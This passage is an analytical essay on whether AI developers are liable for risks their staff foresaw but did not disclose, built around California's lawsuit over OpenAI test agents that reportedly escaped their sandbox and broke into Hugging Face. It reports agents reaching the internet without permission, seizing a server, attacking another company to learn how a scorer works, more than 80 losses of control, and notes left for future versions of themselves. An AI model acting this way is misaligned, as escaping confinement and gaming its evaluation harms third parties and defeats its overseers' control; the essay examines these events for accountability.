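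An AI company could mislead investors by warning that its agents "may" gain access to other organisations' systems if its own logs already show three break-ins, as Anthropic's did in July 2026. Investors would have a harder time basing a claim on an undisclosed prediction that has not yet come true. They would need to show that leaving it out made the company's statements misleading, and a single engineer's worry might not be enough.

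Securities law also protects investors rather than the people an AI system might hurt. A danger to those people is material only if it could cost the company a significant amount, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Under SB 53, by contrast, a fall in share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion damage threshold.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies would set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NPR describes the agreement as nonbinding. Mondaq says the executives endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight.

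An external auditor who reports to a board committee could still give directors a source of information other than the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had no such source in 2022, when Altman told them that the panel had given safety approvals it had not given. But unless the auditor's findings also go to a regulator or the public, outsiders will still depend on the company to tell them what it knew.

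## Who is responsible when a prediction existed but was not published

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show whether a developer is legally responsible for a danger that its staff had noticed but the public had not heard about. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. No court has tested his allegations (The Vanguard, 2026).

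### California's two legal grounds

AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of letting agents into other people's systems without authorisation. The second claim is public nuisance, the ground on which Meta lost in New Mexico. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

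What OpenAI's staff knew matters most to the claim about misleading statements, as in the states' suits over ChatGPT. California alleges that OpenAI assured people it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has since admitted running the July tests without the software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. If its assurances covered those tests, this claim looks strong even if nobody predicted the attack.

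The nuisance claim is harder to judge. Businesses have resisted the spread of such claims. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo, Inc*, a California appeal court declined in January 2026 to intervene early to stop a nuisance claim over a lawful, commonly used product. The decision helps Bonta a little, but it only let the case continue.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $400,000 if the judge counted 80 losses of control against the two named defendants, but each defendant would owe $2.5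 billion if the judge counted a million misled users.

### Was the attack "entirely foreseeable"?

The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. He adds that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

For a harm to be foreseeable in law, its general kind must be predictable, but not every detail. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can foresee an injury without knowing which child will pick it up. Whether a harm was foreseeable therefore depends largely on how the court describes it. Almost any incident is foreseeable if the harm is described as "an agent does something it shouldn't", but nobody foresaw that hundreds of agents would break into Hugging Face to learn how a scorer works.

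A fairer description is that agents practising hacking would get out and break into someone else's computers. By early July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over a server. I think California has a good case on that description, though "entirely" goes too far, since the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI's decade of general warnings adds little, because a company can understand that AI might help hackers without expecting agents in its own tests to attack anyone.

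In the complaint, Bonta is also careful not to claim that OpenAI noticed the signs that its agents had escaped. He alleges that the company "ignored or missed" them, and a company can ignore only what it has noticed. Six days later he wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. That is a stronger accusation than the one he made in court. The public evidence fits "missed" for the agents' probing of Hugging Face in May, but OpenAI's handling of the June alert is closer to "ignored", because staff investigated the alert and let the test continue.

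Bonta emphasizes OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A loss of control counts as a warning only if it happened before the attack and someone at OpenAI had noticed it by then. OpenAI found many of the cases only when it searched its records after the attack, so the number of warnings could be far below 80.

OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out may be a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant, but it does little to show that the problem was unforeseeable. If every major lab had identified the problem, a reasonable developer would have expected it. Other developers also face a lawsuit. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before California's, four nonprofits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking the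 same law.

OpenAI gives a better reply in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), where it says it has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. A company can't necessarily predict a major incident from a series of minor ones. But *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", so the company could hardly describe a second such attack as unforeseeable.

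### The fight over documents

On 30 September, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena ordering it to hand over information. He argued that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models both during testing and after release, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He now alleges that OpenAI sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times.

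Both accounts could be true, because a company decides what to say in a briefing. But a court would most need to know what OpenAI's employees told each other before the attack, which external communications can't show.

Other states had already tried to protect these records. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve everything "relating in any way" to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The demand covered any notes that an agent had left for "future versions of itself", The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports. The attorneys general also warned of penalties for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. A court can, for example, let a jury assume that evidence a company deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case. The states also asked OpenAI to protect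 employees from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

On 20 August, Alabama went further and ordered OpenAI to identify every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety of any model test, and to hand over the related documents. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that this request has no time limit. The order could reveal staff warnings that OpenAI would not volunteer, but it could also make employees more reluctant to write such warnings if they expect their names to end up in a government file.

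OpenAI may be able to withhold some of these documents under legal privilege, which protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice from a lawyer. A related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Privilege covers the communication but not the facts in it. If an engineer emails a company lawyer that agents have reached the internet, the company may be able to withhold the email, but it can't refuse to say whether they did. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary engineering discussion doesn't make it privileged.

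The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) requires OpenAI to list each document it withholds, with its date, author, recipients and a short description. An invented entry might read, "Email, 3 June 2026, from a research engineer to a vice president and a company lawyer, about monitoring of cyber tests." Alabama would then know that someone wrote a warning before the attack and who received it, even without seeing the email. If OpenAI no longer has a document, it must explain who destroyed it, when and why.

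Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow warns that a settlement before trial may prevent this.

### Failure to warn and punitive damages

Failure to warn is the legal claim closest to the idea of an unpublished prediction, but it is not one of California's two claims. In Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), Kristie Carrier, who is suing over the death of Alice Carrier, makes this claim in two forms. Under strict liability, she would have to show that ChatGPT lacked an adequate warning about a risk that experts knew or could have known about at the time, but not that OpenAI was careless. Under negligence, she would have to show that a reasonable company would have warned people.

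An unpublished prediction helps the plaintiff in both forms of a failure-to-warn claim, since a company can't easily argue that a risk was unknowable if its own staff had described it. But these claims mainly cover products and the people who use or encounter them. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's internal research model, so the claim fits the July attack poorly.

Punitive damages punish a defendant, whereas ordinary damages compensate the victim. To win them in California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or senior manager took part in the misconduct or approved it. A ticket that only on-call staff read would therefore probably not be enough, but the emails in which two employees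 warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring might be.

Marcus predicts that punitive damages "will be high" if someone sues over harm caused by OpenAI's agents. The state is asking for civil penalties, so any punitive damages would have to come from another lawsuit, perhaps one by a company that the agents hacked. Marcus compares the emails sent to OpenAI's executives with the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could burst in a rear-end collision. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness before it sold the car. The published parts of the emails describe no such test.

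Florida wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The state's lawyers would presumably need evidence of what Altman himself knew, which is harder to get than evidence of what someone at OpenAI knew.

### The argument for responsibility

Courts apply particular laws, but there is also a moral argument that a company is responsible for a harm it predicted and did not reveal. It has four premises:

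1. The company knew about the danger.
2. Its knowledge was specific enough to act on.
3. It could feasibly have acted.
4. Disclosure would have let other people protect themselves.

Knowledge inside a company is often scattered among its employees. American courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their jobs as the company's knowledge, so OpenAI's statement that its leaders missed the significance of the agents' messages is a weak defence to an ordinary negligence claim. Morally, scattered knowledge can even count against the company, because its leaders decide how information is shared. But it would be unfair to blame an executive personally for a ticket that nobody passed on to them.

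How specific the knowledge must be depends on what the company would do with it. OpenAI could have paused a test in June on fairly vague grounds, since a pause harms almost nobody. Reporting a ChatGPT user to the police takes better evidence, because the user may be innocent. The forecast about GPT-4 and the AI race, at least as OpenAI published it, was too vague to justify a six-month delay.

Feasibility is the easiest premise to establish for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later paused its most capable models and expanded its monitoring. It could have done both in June, though executives who had not yet seen an attack would have found these steps harder to justify. In 2024, Meta could have given parents a way to turn off its chatbots, since it promised such controls the following year.

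The premise about disclosure is true in some cases but doesn't always call for publication. In May, a private message to Hugging Face about the exposed logins would have been enough. In the Tumbler Ridge case, publishing the shooter's messages would have been wrong, and only the police or people close to her could have used the information. Meta's case did call for publication, because millions of parents can't protect their children from a danger they haven't heard about.

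The company can also be responsible without the fourth premise. California argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, and I agree. Warning the neighbours that a dog bites does not entitle its owner to let it run loose. If OpenAI knew enough to stop the agents and could have done so, it is responsible for the attack whether or not a warning would have helped. Failing to warn people would be a separate wrong, which depends on what they could have done with the information.

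### Why one old warning proves little

After a disaster, investigators search a company's files for anyone who predicted it. In a large company they will often find someone, even if nobody there had any skill at prediction.

Suppose employees raise 300 safety warnings a year, and each has a 1% chance of resembling a particular later disaster by luck. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The chance that at least one of them matches is:

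1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Investigators would therefore find an apparently prophetic warning at 95% of companies whose staff were only guessing, and at perhaps 100% of companies whose staff had real foresight. Finding one barely helps to tell the two kinds of company apart.

A more specific warning is much better evidence, because it is less likely to match by luck:

| Invented warning | Chance of matching by luck | Chance that at least one of 300 matches |
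|---|---|---|
| "We don't monitor our tests well enough." | 1 in 100 | 95% |
| "Agents in the cyber tests will escape through the software store and attack another company." | 1 in 10,000 | 3% |

We would be about 34 times as likely to find the second warning if someone had foreseen the attack as if everyone had been guessing. The public parts of the emails that The New York Times described seem closer to the first. The June alert differs from both because it reported something that agents were already doing.

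The example treats the warnings as independent, which they would not be in practice. Ten engineers may complain about the same sandbox because they heard about it from each other. Managers should be far more worried if each engineer found a separate hole in it.

The fact that few warnings come true also doesn't excuse a company from checking them. Suppose that three of the 300 come true each year, and that checking each one costs $50,000 in staff time and delayed tests. Checking them all would cost $15 million, or $5 million for each real danger. If checking usually prevents the harm, and a typical harm costs $50 million, the company should check every warning, but it should not stop every test for six months, which would cost far more. So the calculation is a good defence for a company that investigated a warning and reasonably dismissed it, but a poor one for a company that never investigated.

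Alabama's request for every concern about every test would give investigators the total number of warnings, which they need for this kind of calculation, though it seems excessive if the aim is to learn about one attack. If they asked only for warnings about agents escaping, they would see only the ones that came true and miss hundreds of others.

### Exxon, tobacco and Facebook

People who think AI developers are hiding what they know often compare them with companies in older scandals. Exxon is probably the best example of accurate internal forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared forecasts by the company's scientists between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures, and judged 63 to 83% of them accurate. Meanwhile the company paid for newspaper advertisements that stressed the uncertainty of climate science. Bonta's 2023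 lawsuit against Exxon and other oil companies also included a public nuisance claim.

But Exxon had little secret knowledge. Its scientists published some of their work, and university and government researchers were making similar forecasts. If its critics are right, Exxon's main offence was publicly contradicting its own scientists' conclusions. OpenAI, by contrast, has mostly warned loudly about AI in general while revealing much less about its own incidents. Outsiders also can't repeat OpenAI's tests on a model they can't access, which makes its silence more harmful than Exxon's.

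In 1963 the top lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that nicotine is addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress they believed nicotine was not addictive. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the major companies had deceived the public for decades and that their lawyers had misused legal privilege to keep research secret. This is a good reason to examine AI companies' privilege claims closely.

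The harms of tobacco and AI are not closely comparable. Cigarettes, used as intended, kill a large share of long-term smokers, and by the 1960s the evidence was overwhelming. Most AI cases involve rare events, disputed causes or both. No one has found an AI company document like the 1963 memo, in which someone senior plainly states a fact that the company later denies under oath.

Facebook's research on teenagers is the closest match to the chatbot cases. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies that the company had kept to itself. In one, about a third of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies reported that Instagram made them feel worse. The California Department of Justice still accuses social media companies of knowing about such harms and not telling consumers. Like OpenAI's studies of emotional reliance, Facebook's research covered a product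 already in use and relied partly on users' own reports, which can't prove that the product caused the harm. The main difference is that OpenAI published its studies. Facebook's research also described harm that teenagers were already reporting, so it was more a finding than a prediction.

Disclosure rules could lead companies to restrict internal discussion of safety. Within weeks of the leak, Facebook made some of its internal safety discussions private, so fewer employees could read them.

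### Should developers have to publish their predictions?

A law could require developers to publish every serious risk forecast and test finding. Most of the good objections to such a law are objections to publishing everything at once.

The most serious objection to holding developers responsible for unpublished predictions is that it would discourage research. If every forecast may become evidence in court, cautious lawyers will advise staff to make fewer forecasts, or to discuss them by phone rather than in writing. New Mexico's use of Meta's red-teaming results in court could have this effect.

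One response is to require companies to do the research, so that they gain nothing by staying ignorant. California's SB 53 and the European rules already do this to some extent. But a company can meet such a requirement with shallow tests, so companies also need some assurance that honest work won't be used against them. American aviation offers a model. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days, and NASA publishes the reports without names.

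A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a test finding to prove what a company knew, if the company reported the finding promptly and acted on it. The rule should require action because otherwise a developer could report a danger, ignore it and keep the report out of court, which would be worse than the present system.

Publishing a flaw before anyone has repaired it can also help attackers, so security researchers usually tell the software's maker first, as OpenAI did with JFrog, and publish later. Confidential reporting to a government office also keeps details from attackers, but it protects the public only if officials read the reports, understand them and can act on them.

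Companies also worry about trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that in December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law on disclosing training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". This objection is more plausible for training data than for risk forecasts. A competitor could learn something from a list of datasets, but almost nothing from the statement that agents have a one in ten chance of escaping this year. If a forecast depends on secret details, an outside auditor could read all of it and publish a conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it. The auditor would need the freedom to examine the warnings as well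 as the attack, which METR and Redwood Research did not have.

The last objection is that predictions can mislead. If companies published 300 warnings a year and only three came true, readers would soon stop paying attention. A 1986 California law requires warnings about chemicals that may cause cancer, and people see them in so many car parks and coffee shops that they rarely take notice. Developers could make their forecasts more useful by giving probabilities and dates, then publishing the results each year. If a company gave each of 50 dangers a 10% chance and five happened, readers would have some reason to trust its forecasts, whereas 20 would show that it underestimates its risks.

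I would therefore require developers to warn, within days, the people who can prevent a harm, give regulators the full forecast in confidence, and publish a summary once the danger has passed or after a fixed period, such as 90 days. Under this rule, the team that saw agents on the internet in late May would have had to find out which sites the agents were visiting, and OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face in early June.
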